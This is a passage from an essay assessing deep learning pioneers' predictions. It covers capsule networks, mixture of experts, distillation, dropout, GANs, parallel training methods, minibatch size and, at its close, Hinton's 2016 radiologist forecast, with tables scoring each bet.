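Capsules in one layer stand for parts and those in the next layer for wholes. The position and tilt of a nose imply where the face must be, so each part capsule i multiplies its output by a learned matrix to predict the output of every whole j. Routing by agreement then decides which whole each part belongs to:

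1. Each part starts with equal weights for all the wholes, adding up to 1. With ten digits to choose from, each weight is 0.1.
2. Each whole adds up the predictions it receives, multiplied by their weights, and squashes the sum to get its output.
3. The network multiplies each prediction by that output, number by number, and adds up the results. The total is large when the two vectors point the same way.
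4. It adds this total to the part's score for that whole, turns the scores back into weights with a softmax and repeats the process, three rounds in all.

If a part's prediction has an agreement score of 1 for one digit and 0 for the other nine, its weight for that digit rises from 0.10 to 0.23 after one round. Matching predictions therefore reinforce one another, while stray ones lose influence.

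The argument for capsule networks was that they would avoid exponential growth in detectors or training examples. A convolutional network handles shifted objects by applying the same detectors everywhere. For rotation, scale and skew, it needs extra detectors or training examples for every combination, and the number of combinations multiplies with each new kind of variation. A capsule network needs one matrix for each pair of part and whole, because a nose has the same spatial relation to its face from every viewpoint.

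The first results were good on small problems. On MNIST, the capsule network had an error rate of 0.25 per cent, against 0.39 per cent for a comparable convolutional network. On pairs of overlapping digits, the rates were 5.2 and 8.1 per cent, though the capsule network had fewer than half as many parameters. On digits distorted in ways that neither network had seen in training, the capsule network got 79 per cent right and the convolutional network 66 per cent. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, an ensemble of seven capsule networks had an error rate of 10.6 per cent, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on it. Sabour and colleagues attributed this partly to the varied backgrounds, because capsules tend to account for everything in a picture.

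"Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" concluded that there were "fundamental representational reasons" to think capsules the better approach, but that they probably needed many more small insights before they could outperform a mature technology.

### Did the hardware defeat capsules?

Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, found that capsules ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on the chips that almost all machine learning research relied on, GPUs and Google's TPUs. Software for those chips gets its speed from a small set of hand-tuned routines, such as convolution, and capsule routing matched none of them. Tools that generate new routines automatically didn't solve the problem. In one trial, a tool searched for an hour for a way to run an ordinary convolution and produced code that was eight times too slow. The best workaround was to build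 capsules out of the existing routines, which meant copying and rearranging about 100 times more data than the calculation required.

The original design also grows quickly with the number of categories. For handwritten digits, it had 1,152 capsules for parts and ten for whole digits, with a matrix of 128 numbers for each pair, or 11,520 matrices. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the same layer would need 1.15 million matrices, or about 147 million parameters, even if the images were as small as those of the digits.

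Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, used capsules as an example of a wider problem, that an idea may beat an equally good rival because it suits the available hardware and software. An idea that runs slowly gets smaller tests and so looks worse. Nobody then pays for chips to suit it, because a new generation typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. Hooker's best example is neural networks themselves. Most of the algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at multiplying large tables of numbers, and progress had to wait until researchers used the graphics chips (GPUs) made for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

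The argument is difficult to test, as Hooker admits, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. But there is separate evidence about capsules. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) tested 121 designs on small images, where speed was not the obstacle. They did not find the hierarchy of parts and wholes that capsules were supposed to build. In a typical network with 16 capsules per layer, only about six in the fourth layer were still active after training, because the gradient had faded before it reached the others. The routing in the middle layers hardly changed from one picture to the next. They also cited earlier work by other groups in which adding layers did not improve accuracy and removing the routing made networks better at handling distorted images. The best capsule network they knew of identified 60 per cent of ImageNet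 pictures correctly, compared with about 90 per cent for leading convolutional networks and Transformers.

Poor tools probably explain why few groups tried large capsule networks, but not why the small ones failed to do what Hinton had designed them for. Hardware better explains the Transformer's success. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) calls the Transformer the winner of the GPU era because its calculations reduce to matrix multiplication. Sabour and colleagues had described their routing as a form of attention, and both methods multiply vectors and apply a softmax to decide where information goes. The Transformer does this in a single pass, which GPUs handle very well, while capsules need several rounds. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for Transformers could now hold back rivals such as text diffusion, which refines a whole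 passage at once.

Hinton kept revising the idea. At a conference in February 2020 he introduced a version that learned without labels and told the audience to forget the earlier ones, because "they were all wrong, but this one's right", according to AIhub (2020). A year later Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, proposed another design, GLOM, in which neighbouring patches of an image settle on matching vectors if they belong to the same object. He published it as an idea without a working system. *Modern GLOM* (2026) describes a continuing attempt to build one and lists two familiar problems: the network has to learn which whole each part belongs to, and the vectors for different wholes tend to become identical.

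### The search for something better than backpropagation

Hinton published the best-known paper on backpropagation in 1986 with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams. In 2017 a Princeton psychologist told MIT Technology Review that all of deep learning was based on it. That September Hinton told the news site Axios, "My view is throw it all away and start again." Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017) reproduces part of the Axios report.

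Hinton later complained that Axios had left out the context. He said he had been talking about how to understand the brain and had never wanted people to abandon the method behind everything that worked. But Axios also reported him saying that substantial progress would probably require entirely new methods, which is a claim about AI. His view of the brain kept shifting. In 2014 he saw a small chance that the cortex used backpropagation, in 2017 he was suspicious of it, and in 2020 he published a theory of how the brain might do something similar.

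Backpropagation is an awkward model of the brain because it needs to send precise error signals backwards through the same connections, and nobody has found neurons doing this. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022) Hinton removed the backward pass. The network processes a real example and then a fake one, such as a picture of a 7 with the label "3" written into its corner. Every layer has its own goal, which is to be very active for real examples and quiet for fake ones. If yⱼ are the activities in a layer and θ is a threshold, the layer's estimate that the example is real is

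p = σ( Σⱼ yⱼ² − θ )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each layer adjusts its own connections to improve this estimate, so no error has to travel back from the layers above. Before passing its output on, a layer rescales it to a standard length, since otherwise the next layer could simply copy the answer.

Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm had an error rate of 1.36 per cent on MNIST after 60 passes through the data. Backpropagation needed about 20 passes to do as well. Hinton wrote that the new method was unlikely to replace backpropagation except where electrical power was scarce. He hoped it would suit cheap analogue chips, because backpropagation requires knowing exactly how a chip behaves, which is impossible for these chips.

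He said in a 2023 University of Toronto interview that the experiment had convinced him that backpropagation would beat any algorithm inspired by the brain, according to a reader's comment under the forum essay *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*. In interviews that spring he pointed out that a large language model has at most about a trillion connections and the brain has 100 trillion, yet the model stores far more facts than any person knows.

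This comparison shows that backpropagation is better at storing knowledge in a limited number of connections. But a language model reads far more words than a person hears, which is perhaps a few hundred million by the age of thirty. The brain has many more connections and much less experience than a language model, so each may have the learning method that suits its situation. Whether backpropagation is better overall depends on whether a shortage of connections or a shortage of experience matters more.

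In his December 2024 talk, Sutskever said that biological inspiration had been hugely successful but very modest, since it amounted to deciding to use neurons, and that more detailed inspiration had been hard to come by. In 2015 he had himself used the brain to argue that ten layers were enough. His 2024 summary is a little too severe, because convolutional networks descend from Kunihiko Fukushima's work around 1980, which copied what physiologists had learned about the visual cortex. LeCun's version dominated computer vision for years. But the Transformer has no comparable source in neuroscience, and capsules, the most detailed attempt to copy human vision, failed.

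### Mixture of experts

Hinton's older idea of dividing work among specialists did much better. He had proposed it in 1991 with Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Steven Nowlan. Noam Shazeer, Hinton, Dean and colleagues turned it into a way of building enormous networks in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). They replaced one layer with many separate sub-networks, the experts, and a small router that chooses among them for each token x:

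1. The router multiplies x by a learned table to get one score for each expert. During training it adds some random noise, so that other experts get a chance.
2. It keeps the k highest scores and discards the rest.
3. A softmax turns those k scores into weights gᵢ.
4. Only the chosen experts Eᵢ process the token, and the layer's output is Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x).

A mixture-of-experts network can hold a great deal of knowledge but uses only a small part of it for each token. Left alone, the router tends to favour a few experts, which then get more training and improve, so it favours them even more. "Outrageously Large Neural Networks" (2017) added a penalty for uneven use. Its largest network had 137 billion parameters, three years before GPT-3, and placed the experts between LSTM layers. When the LSTM fell out of use, developers moved the experts into Transformers.

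The design also suited the hardware. Shazeer's team noted that GPUs are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, so each routing decision should switch a large block of the network on or off. The computation within each block is ordinary matrix multiplication. Capsules, by contrast, used thousands of small routing decisions and repeated them.

Most of the largest open-weight models are now mixtures of experts. DeepSeek-V3, the basis of R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. In most of its layers, each token goes through eight of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, uses 32 billion out of a trillion.

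### Distillation

A large network can also train a small one. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean argued that a network's wrong answers contain useful information. A good network that sees a picture of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but it gives a far tinier one to "carrot", and this difference shows how it groups things. To make the small probabilities large enough to learn from, they divided the network's raw scores zᵢ by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax:

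qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If the scores are 10, 5 and 0, the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 99.3, 0.7 and 0.005 per cent, so the student network learns little beyond the top answer. At a temperature of 5, they are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The student trains to match these softened probabilities at the same temperature, usually with some weight on the correct labels.

On MNIST, the large network made 67 mistakes, a smaller one trained in the normal way made 146, and the same small network trained by distillation made 74. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the examples used for distillation. After they corrected one setting that made the small network answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned to recognise them from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

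The three acknowledged that others had compressed models in a similar way since 2006. Dean has since recalled that the main NIPS conference rejected the paper in 2014 as unlikely to have much impact. Distillation is now routine. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash by distilling the larger 1.5 Pro, and its small Gemma 2 models learned from a larger model's probabilities for each token. Developers also use the word for a simpler method, training the student on text the teacher has written. DeepSeek made six smaller reasoning models this way from R1's written answers, without the softened probabilities of the 2015 formula.

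### Dropout

Hinton, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and two colleagues introduced dropout in 2012, and that year it helped keep AlexNet from memorising its training photographs. Dropout switches off some of the units, often about half, at each training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others. In a January 2015 essay, Sutskever recommended it, writing that there was "little reason to not do it". He also advised patience, because networks with dropout keep improving for longer.

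This was sound advice for networks that trained on the same million photographs dozens of times and could memorise them. A language model in pre-training processes most of its text about once, so it has little chance to overfit, and dropout mainly makes it learn more slowly. OpenAI's first GPT, in 2018, used a dropout rate of 10 per cent. Google pre-trained PaLM without dropout in 2022, though it sometimes used dropout when fine-tuning on smaller datasets. Houjun Liu, John Bauer and Christopher Manning found in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) that their models did better without it. Dropout remains useful where data is scarce, as it usually was in 2015.

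### Generative adversarial networks

Ian Goodfellow, Bengio and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in 2014. A generator G turns random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. The two train against each other on the same formula, which D tries to make large and G tries to make small:

E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

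Here x is a real image and E means an average. If G matches the real images perfectly, D's best answer is always 0.5.

In July 2016 LeCun wrote on Quora that GANs and their variations were "the most interesting idea in the last 10 years in ML". GANs made the most realistic artificial images for about five years. Belgrave and colleagues counted more than 85,000 citations of the GAN paper by late 2024, over three times as many as Sutskever's translation paper had. But the competition between a GAN's generator and discriminator is unstable. If the discriminator becomes too good, the generator learns nothing. The generator may also end up producing only a few images that the discriminator classifies as real.

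Diffusion models avoid the contest. The trainer adds random noise ε to a real image and trains one network to estimate that noise:

loss = ‖ ε − ε̂(noisy image, noise level) ‖²

To make a new image, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time. Its training target is fixed, so its training is much steadier than a GAN's. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol reported results on ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. Their model scored 4.59 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, against 6.95 for the best-known GAN.

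GANs are still faster than diffusion models because they make an image in one pass, and some diffusion systems use their central idea, which is to train a network against a discriminator. Stable Diffusion uses a discriminator to train the network that compresses its images. In 2023 its makers also used one, together with distillation, to cut the number of noise-removing steps to between one and four.

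### Were the inventors worse at judging their own ideas?

Hinton and Terry Sejnowski invented Boltzmann machines, which are networks of randomly switching units, in the 1980s. According to FastML, LeCun said in 2014 that he liked the idea but that it did not scale well. In a 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton called it a great idea that had never worked very well.

But the other cases do not fit. Hinton was right to back mixture of experts and distillation, which were also his own inventions. In 2017 he seems to have undervalued backpropagation, the invention he was most closely associated with. LeCun overrated GANs and Sutskever overrated the Neural Turing Machine, both of which other people had invented. These few cases give no reason to think that the founders judged their own work less accurately than other people's.

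The founders did give up their own ideas more slowly. LeCun dropped adversarial training within a few years, but Hinton had been writing about parts and wholes since 1979 and was still redesigning capsules in 2021. He told Ford in 2018 that researchers who think the field is going wrong should follow their intuitions, even though they are "quite likely to be wrong", because otherwise everyone will get stuck. That is a reasonable way to choose research, since one success such as neural networks can make up for many failures. It also means that Hinton's enthusiasm for a project never implied that he thought it would probably work.

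| Bet | Direction | Method | Timing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling is a big mistake (Hinton, 2014) | Right that networks could do without it | Wrong about the replacement | None given | Held in part |
| Capsules will overtake convolutional networks (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) | Wrong | Wrong | None given | Failed |
| Progress needs a replacement for backpropagation (Hinton, 2017) | Wrong | None given | None given | Failed |
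| Backpropagation may learn better than the brain (Hinton, 2023) | Right about knowledge per connection, doubtful about learning from little data | Not applicable | None given | Open |
| Useful inspiration from biology amounted to using neurons (Sutskever, 2024) | Mostly right, though convolution is an exception | Not applicable | None given | Held in part |
| Routing tokens to a few experts allows far larger networks (Shazeer, Hinton, Dean and colleagues, 2017) | Right | Right | None given | Held |
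| A small network can learn from a large one's probabilities (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) | Right | Right, though many developers now use written answers | None given | Held |
| There is little reason not to use dropout (Sutskever, 2015) | Right for small datasets, wrong for pre-training | Not applicable | None given | Held in part |
| GANs are the most interesting idea in ten years (LeCun, 2016) | Right about their influence | Diffusion took the lead in images | Led until about 2021 | Held in part |

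## Were they right about how to spread training over many machines?

Shazeer's largest mixture-of-experts network was far too big for one chip to store. Training a network that size requires dividing the work among many chips, and between 2012 and 2018 the founders and their colleagues made several predictions about the best way to do it.

Suppose four chips train a network of four equal layers on a minibatch of eight photographs. With data parallelism, every chip holds a copy of the whole network and processes two of the photographs. The chips then average their gradients so all four copies take the same step. With model parallelism, each chip holds a quarter of the units in every layer and works on all eight photographs, and the chips exchange results after each layer. With pipeline parallelism, each chip holds one whole layer and passes its output to the next chip, as on an assembly line.

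In data parallelism, every chip must hold the whole network, and the chips must exchange a number for every parameter at every step. Model parallelism saves memory, but the chips communicate constantly. A pipeline also saves memory and sends little data, but if a batch of eight photographs goes through four chips together, three of the chips are always idle.

### DistBelief and training without waiting

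Jeff Dean wrote his 1990 undergraduate thesis on training neural networks in parallel. In his 2021 essay *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, he recalls being convinced that using 64 processors instead of one would let the networks solve more interesting tasks. He was right that they needed more computing power, but they turned out to need about a million times more, roughly 16,000 times his estimate.

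At Google he tried again with many more processors. In 2012 Dean, Corrado and colleagues, in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, described DistBelief, a system for training one network on thousands of ordinary machines. It ran many copies of the network, and a central store called a parameter server held the current parameters. Each copy repeated three steps:

1. It fetched the latest parameters from the server.
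2. It calculated a gradient on its own minibatch.
3. It sent the gradient to the server, which changed the parameters at once.

Training was asynchronous, meaning that no copy waited for any other, so a slow or broken machine held up only its own copy. But other copies had usually changed the parameters by the time a gradient arrived, so the gradient was slightly out of date. Dean's team admitted there was little theory to show this was safe, but found that it worked remarkably well in practice. A speech network with 42 million parameters reached a given accuracy in less than a tenth of the time a GPU needed. An image network with 1.7 billion parameters, about 30 times larger than any in the earlier literature, improved on the best known accuracy for 21,000 categories of ImageNet by more than 60 per cent in relative terms.

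Google's researchers soon had doubts about asynchronous training. *TensorFlow* (2016), which describes the successor to DistBelief, reports that the team had designed the new system for asynchronous training but had begun to experiment with synchronous training, in which all copies of the model wait for one another and then update together. In *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2017) found that when 40 machines trained an 18-layer image network, the gradients for the lowest layer were on average 39 updates out of date. In a small test on handwritten digits, the error rate rose from 0.36 per cent to 0.47 per cent with gradients 20 updates old and to 0.79 per cent with gradients 50 updates old.

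Waiting has a drawback too, because each step takes as long as the slowest machine. In a run with 100 machines, the 98th gradient arrived within two seconds in 80 per cent of steps, but the last one did so in only 30 per cent, and the longest wait was 310 seconds. Chen's team therefore added a few spare machines and ignored the last gradients to arrive. They estimated that a group of 100 machines would finish training soonest if it waited for only 96 gradients at each step. On ImageNet, this method was about half a percentage point more accurate than asynchronous training. It took three hours longer with 53 machines but 18 hours less with 212.

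Large language models have mostly used synchronous training since then, despite its fragility. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on up to 16,000 GPUs. One faulty GPU could force the whole job to restart, and over 54 days there were 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Meta still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training, mainly because it automated recovery.

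Synchronous training may not work with millions of chips, and Google has returned to asynchronous training for this reason. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides the chips into independent groups called learners. Each learner trains its own copy of the model and regularly sends its accumulated changes to a central program, which merges them as soon as it has changes from enough learners. The Google team simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. In the simulation, ordinary synchronous training spent 40 per cent of the time on useful work, compared with 86 per cent for training with 16 learners. The team's real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips.

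Dean (2026) responded to the revival by linking to the 2012 paper and pointing out that Google had been working on asynchronous techniques for about 14 years. He deserves some credit, because tolerance of broken machines was a selling point of DistBelief. But DistBelief's problems came from applying every gradient to shared parameters that had changed since the gradient was computed. A DiLoCo learner instead applies each gradient immediately to its own copy of the parameters, and only the merged changes arrive late.

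### Krizhevsky's trick

Krizhevsky (2014), in *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, noticed that the convolutional layers in the image networks of the time did 90 to 95 per cent of the computation but had only about 5 per cent of the parameters. The other 95 per cent or so were in the fully connected layers at the end, which connected every unit to every unit in the next layer and did little of the computation.

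Data parallelism sends parameters between chips, while model parallelism sends the outputs of units. To limit this communication, Krizhevsky used data parallelism for the convolutional layers, which have few parameters, and model parallelism for the fully connected layers, which have small outputs. Eight GPUs cut the training time from 98 hours to 15.7, a speed-up of 6.25. Another group had trained a similar network on eight GPUs with asynchronous updates and achieved a speed-up of 3.2, with a noticeably higher error rate.

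Krizhevsky wrote that his method scaled "significantly better than all alternatives" on modern convolutional networks, and in 2014 the evidence supported him. The method did not last long, because the ResNets of 2015 had only one fully connected layer, which left little to gain from model parallelism.

His recipe has fallen out of use, but engineers still follow his reasoning and divide each part of a network where the chips will have to send each other the least data. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model trained on 2,048 GPUs. DeepSeek spread the experts over groups of 64 GPUs and the layers over 16 such groups, so one copy of the model took up 1,024 GPUs. The cluster held two copies, which DeepSeek trained with data parallelism.

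### One layer per GPU

Sutskever's 2014 translation system was too slow on one GPU, which processed about 1,700 words a second. Sutskever and colleagues put each of the four LSTM layers on its own GPU and used four more to share the last calculation, which gives each of 80,000 French words a probability. Each layer passed on its results as soon as it had them, so the bottom layer could start on the next word while the layer above was still processing the current one.

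The eight GPUs processed 6,300 words a second, a speed-up of 3.7. This was slightly better than the 3.5 on Sutskever's slide, but more than half of the extra computing power was wasted. A follow-up paper, *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (2014), used the same scheme for a six-layer network and reached 5,400 words a second.

The uneven division of work among the GPUs probably explains much of the waste. The last calculation used 80 million connection strengths for each French word, whereas one LSTM layer used 8 million. Four GPUs shared that calculation, but each still handled 20 million, so the LSTM layers had to wait for them. Those four GPUs were idle while the system processed the English. If computing time is proportional to the number of connections used, a sentence pair of average length could have run at most about 5.2 times as fast as on one GPU, even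 with no communication delays.

### Is pipelining unwise?

When Sutskever showed this slide again in December 2024, his comment was that "pipelining is not wise". A simple formula gives the main objection to pipelines. Engineers cut a minibatch into m smaller groups, called micro-batches, and send them one after another through p stages. The first micro-batch takes p steps to come out at the end, and each of the others comes out one step after the one before it. The whole minibatch therefore takes m + p − 1 steps, and every stage works during m of them:

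utilisation = m / (m + p − 1)

| Micro-batches (m) | Steps with 8 stages | Share of time each chip works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12.5 per cent |
| 8 | 15 | 53 per cent |
| 56 | 63 | 89 per cent |

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) made the method popular with *GPipe* and called the idle time negligible once there were at least four times as many micro-batches as stages. That understates it, since by the formula, chips are still idle 18 per cent of the time with eight stages and 32 micro-batches. In their measurements, a Transformer on eight chips ran 6.3 times as fast as when only one chip worked at a time, close to the 6.6 the formula gives. A convolutional network ran only 3.5 times as fast because its layers were harder to divide evenly, a problem that also held back Sutskever's translator.

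Engineers have since found ways to shorten the wait. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) describes interleaving, in which each chip holds c separate slices of the network instead of one continuous slice. This divides the idle time by c. With eight stages, eight micro-batches and two slices per chip, utilisation rises from 53 to 70 per cent. The chips have to send more data to each other, but this is usually worthwhile, according to *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024).

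Two of the best-documented large training runs of 2024 used pipelines. Meta trained Llama 3 with interleaved pipelines, data parallelism and model parallelism, spreading each copy of the model over 128 GPUs. DeepSeek's report, published in the same month as Sutskever's talk, described a pipeline of 16 stages. By the formula, a plain pipeline of that length needs 135 micro-batches to keep its chips busy 90 per cent of the time. DeepSeek instead wrote its own schedule, DualPipe, which leaves fewer gaps and sends data while the chips are calculating. Work on such schedules has continued, and *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites both DualPipe and a "zero-bubble" schedule.

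Google has less need for pipelines. It trained its PaLM model without them in 2022, on 6,144 of its own chips, and the *Decoupled DiLoCo* paper lists data, tensor and sequence parallelism as examples of the normal approach (tensor parallelism is the current name for splitting within a layer). The reason may be hardware. In an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, explained that Google has long had fast connections among large groups of chips. Nvidia's fast connections joined only eight GPUs in one generation and 72 in the next. A pipeline sends so little data that it can run over the slower network between groups.

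Pope said that pipelining is certainly used in training at massive scale, but he called it "a massive hassle". Meta, for example, removed one layer from its first stage, which used more memory than the others, and one from its last stage, which was the slowest. Pipelining also restricts network design. Patel cited Moonshot's Kimi, in which layers use the outputs of several earlier layers. A pipeline may have put those earlier layers on other chips.

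Sutskever therefore had good reasons to dislike pipelines, and his 2014 version, which divided the work unevenly, deserved criticism. But his later verdict was wrong as a general rule, because Meta and DeepSeek could choose any method and decided that a pipeline was worth the trouble.

### How large should a minibatch be?

Using more chips generally means using larger minibatches, since each chip needs enough examples to keep it busy. In his January 2015 essay, Sutskever advised readers to use the smallest minibatch that ran efficiently on their machine, and mentioned a size of 128. He warned that very large minibatches work less well and overfit more. LeCun went much further in April 2018, when he posted, "Friends dont let friends use minibatches larger than 32." He was recommending a paper by Dominic Masters and Carlo Luschi, who got their best accuracy on image tests with minibatches of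 32 or fewer examples. LeCun blamed the use of larger minibatches on GPUs, which are inefficient on small ones.

Krizhevsky's 2014 experiments supported the warning. When he raised the minibatch from 128 images to 1,024, the error rate on ImageNet rose from 42.3 to 43.3 per cent. He removed nearly half of that increase by updating the fully connected layers after every 128 images.

But researchers at LeCun's own laboratory had already shown how to avoid most of the harm. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), by Priya Goyal and colleagues at Facebook, described training a ResNet on ImageNet in one hour with 256 GPUs and minibatches of 8,192 images. The network's error rate was 23.74 per cent, compared with 23.60 with minibatches of 256. They increased the learning rate in proportion to the minibatch size, raising it gradually to that level over the first few passes through the data. Krizhevsky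 had scaled the learning rate in the same proportion three years earlier. Theory recommended scaling it with the square root of the minibatch size, and he admitted that he could not explain why the larger increase worked better. With minibatches well beyond 8,192 images, the error rate climbed quickly.

Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI explained the limit in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). The gradient from a minibatch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all possible data. Adding examples reduces the noise, but once the estimate is accurate, more examples add little. The changeover happens at the critical batch size, which is roughly

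B_crit ≈ tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here G is the true gradient, and tr(Σ) measures how widely the gradients of single examples scatter around it. For a minibatch of size B, the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given loss are about

S = S_min · (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min · (1 + B/B_crit)

S_min is the number of steps needed with very large minibatches, and E_min is the number of examples needed with very small ones. At the critical minibatch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. At a tenth of the critical size, it uses only 10 per cent more examples than the minimum but 11 times as many steps. At ten times the critical size, it takes only 10 per cent more steps than the minimum but uses 11 times as many examples, so most of the computation is wasted.

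As a rough example, the network Chen's team trained needed 137,500 steps when 50 machines contributed to each step and 76,200 when 100 did. The formula then gives a critical size of about 410 machines' worth of images, so even 100 machines were using their data efficiently.

McCandlish's team found critical sizes ranging from tens of images for simple tasks to millions of game frames for programs that played the video game Dota 2. The critical size also grew during training, because the gradient shrinks as the network improves but the noise does not. No fixed number such as 32 could suit all these cases. Meta's training of Llama 3 fits the theory. Meta started with minibatches of 4 million tokens, doubled them early in training and doubled them again after 2.87 trillion tokens, to 16 million, or about 2,000 passages of 8,192 tokens. If Meta had followed LeCun's rule and used 32 such passages,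 each of its 16,000 GPUs would have had about 16 tokens to work on.

Sutskever's advice has held up better than LeCun's. Pope told Patel that smaller minibatches are always better for learning, because each step uses fresher information, but that the best size balances this against the speed of the machines. Sutskever recommended something close to this. His warning about overfitting, like his advice on dropout, matters much less in pre-training.

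### Did universities catch up?

According to the *Brief Summary of the Panel Discussion at DL Workshop @ICML 2015*, LeCun predicted that the gap in computing infrastructure between industry and university laboratories would shrink. Cho was surprised and wrote that he was more pessimistic.

Cho was right. Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders and colleagues studied 500 AI supercomputers for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and found that companies' share of the total computing power rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025. Governments and universities together had less than 20 per cent. Companies also have far more to spend. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion in one quarter of 2026, more than the US National Science Foundation's annual budget of about $9 billion, which has to support every branch of science.

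On the panel, Bengio, Hassabis, Lawrence and Murphy argued instead that industry's resources were not necessarily a problem for universities. Murphy compared academics to the Russians in the space race and suggested that a lack of resources might help them find better algorithms. Llama 3 is some evidence for this. To teach the model which answers people prefer, Meta chose direct preference optimisation, a method from Stanford, over a reinforcement learning method from OpenAI. Meta found that Stanford's method needed less compute and performed better on large models. But no university could have paid to train the model that the method improved.

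### Schmidhuber's short program

Schmidhuber told the same panel that the code for truly working AI would eventually be so short and simple that high school students would play around with it. Cho took this to mean that nobody needed to worry about companies monopolising AI.

The prediction about the code was good. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a teaching program, defines a GPT model in about 300 lines of Python and trains it with about 300 more, using the same basic method that produced GPT-3. A student with one graphics card can train a small model on Shakespeare's plays within minutes and change the program to see what happens.

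But short code did not prevent a concentration of power, because code is the cheapest part of a large model. The student's 600 lines would need trillions of words and thousands of GPUs to produce a useful chatbot. Training at that scale also takes a lot of long, complicated code, such as Meta's tools for finding one slow GPU among 16,000. Companies that publish their models' parameters have done more to spread the technology than short code has, since a student can download a finished model and skip the expensive training.

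| Bet | Direction | Method | Timing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous training works well for deep networks on thousands of machines (Dean and colleagues, 2012) | Right about the number of machines | Lost to synchronous training, and now returning in a different form | None given | Held in part |
| Split convolutional layers by data and fully connected layers by model (Krizhevsky, 2014) | Right | The reasoning lasted, but the recipe did not | None given | Held in part |
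| Put each layer on its own GPU (Sutskever, 2014) | Right that dividing a network by layers can pay off | Needed micro-batches and evenly loaded stages | None given | Held in part |
| Pipelining is not wise (Sutskever, 2024) | Wrong as a general rule | Not applicable | None given | Failed |
| Very large minibatches work less well and overfit more (Sutskever, 2015) | Right for small datasets, mostly irrelevant to pre-training | Not applicable | None given | Held in part |
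| Nobody should use minibatches larger than 32 (LeCun, 2018) | Wrong | Not applicable | None given | Failed |
| The computing gap between industry and universities will shrink (LeCun, 2015) | Wrong | None given | None given | Failed |
| Code for true AI will be short enough for high school students (Schmidhuber, 2015) | Right about the basic method, wrong about its effect on monopoly | Not applicable | "Eventually" | Held in part |

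## What happened to the predictions that came with a date?

Most of the founders' predictions, like Schmidhuber's "eventually," had no deadline. The best-known exception is Hinton's prediction about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. In October 2016 he said AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. Both deadlines have now passed.

### The radiologist prediction

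Hinton made the remark at a conference on AI and business in Toronto. About 600 delegates attended, according to the University of Toronto's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016), and he shared the stage with Bengio and Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He said that people "should stop training radiologists now" because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. His reason, according to the forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, was that a program can get a lot more experience than a doctor. The New Republic (2024) quotes him allowing for a longer wait: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

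The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that Hinton spoke with extraordinary confidence and that neither Bengio nor Sutton objected. Hinton remembers making the prediction at a hospital. He told *The New Yorker* in 2017 that it "did not go down too well" there, according to a passage that a forum user copied out at AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he again said it was at a hospital and that he hadn't thought of it as a public statement. He may well have said it twice. The conference version is the one to score because it is on video.

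Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training people. The prediction concerns capability, meaning what a system can do when tested. The advice also depends on adoption, meaning whether people use the system and how their work then changes.

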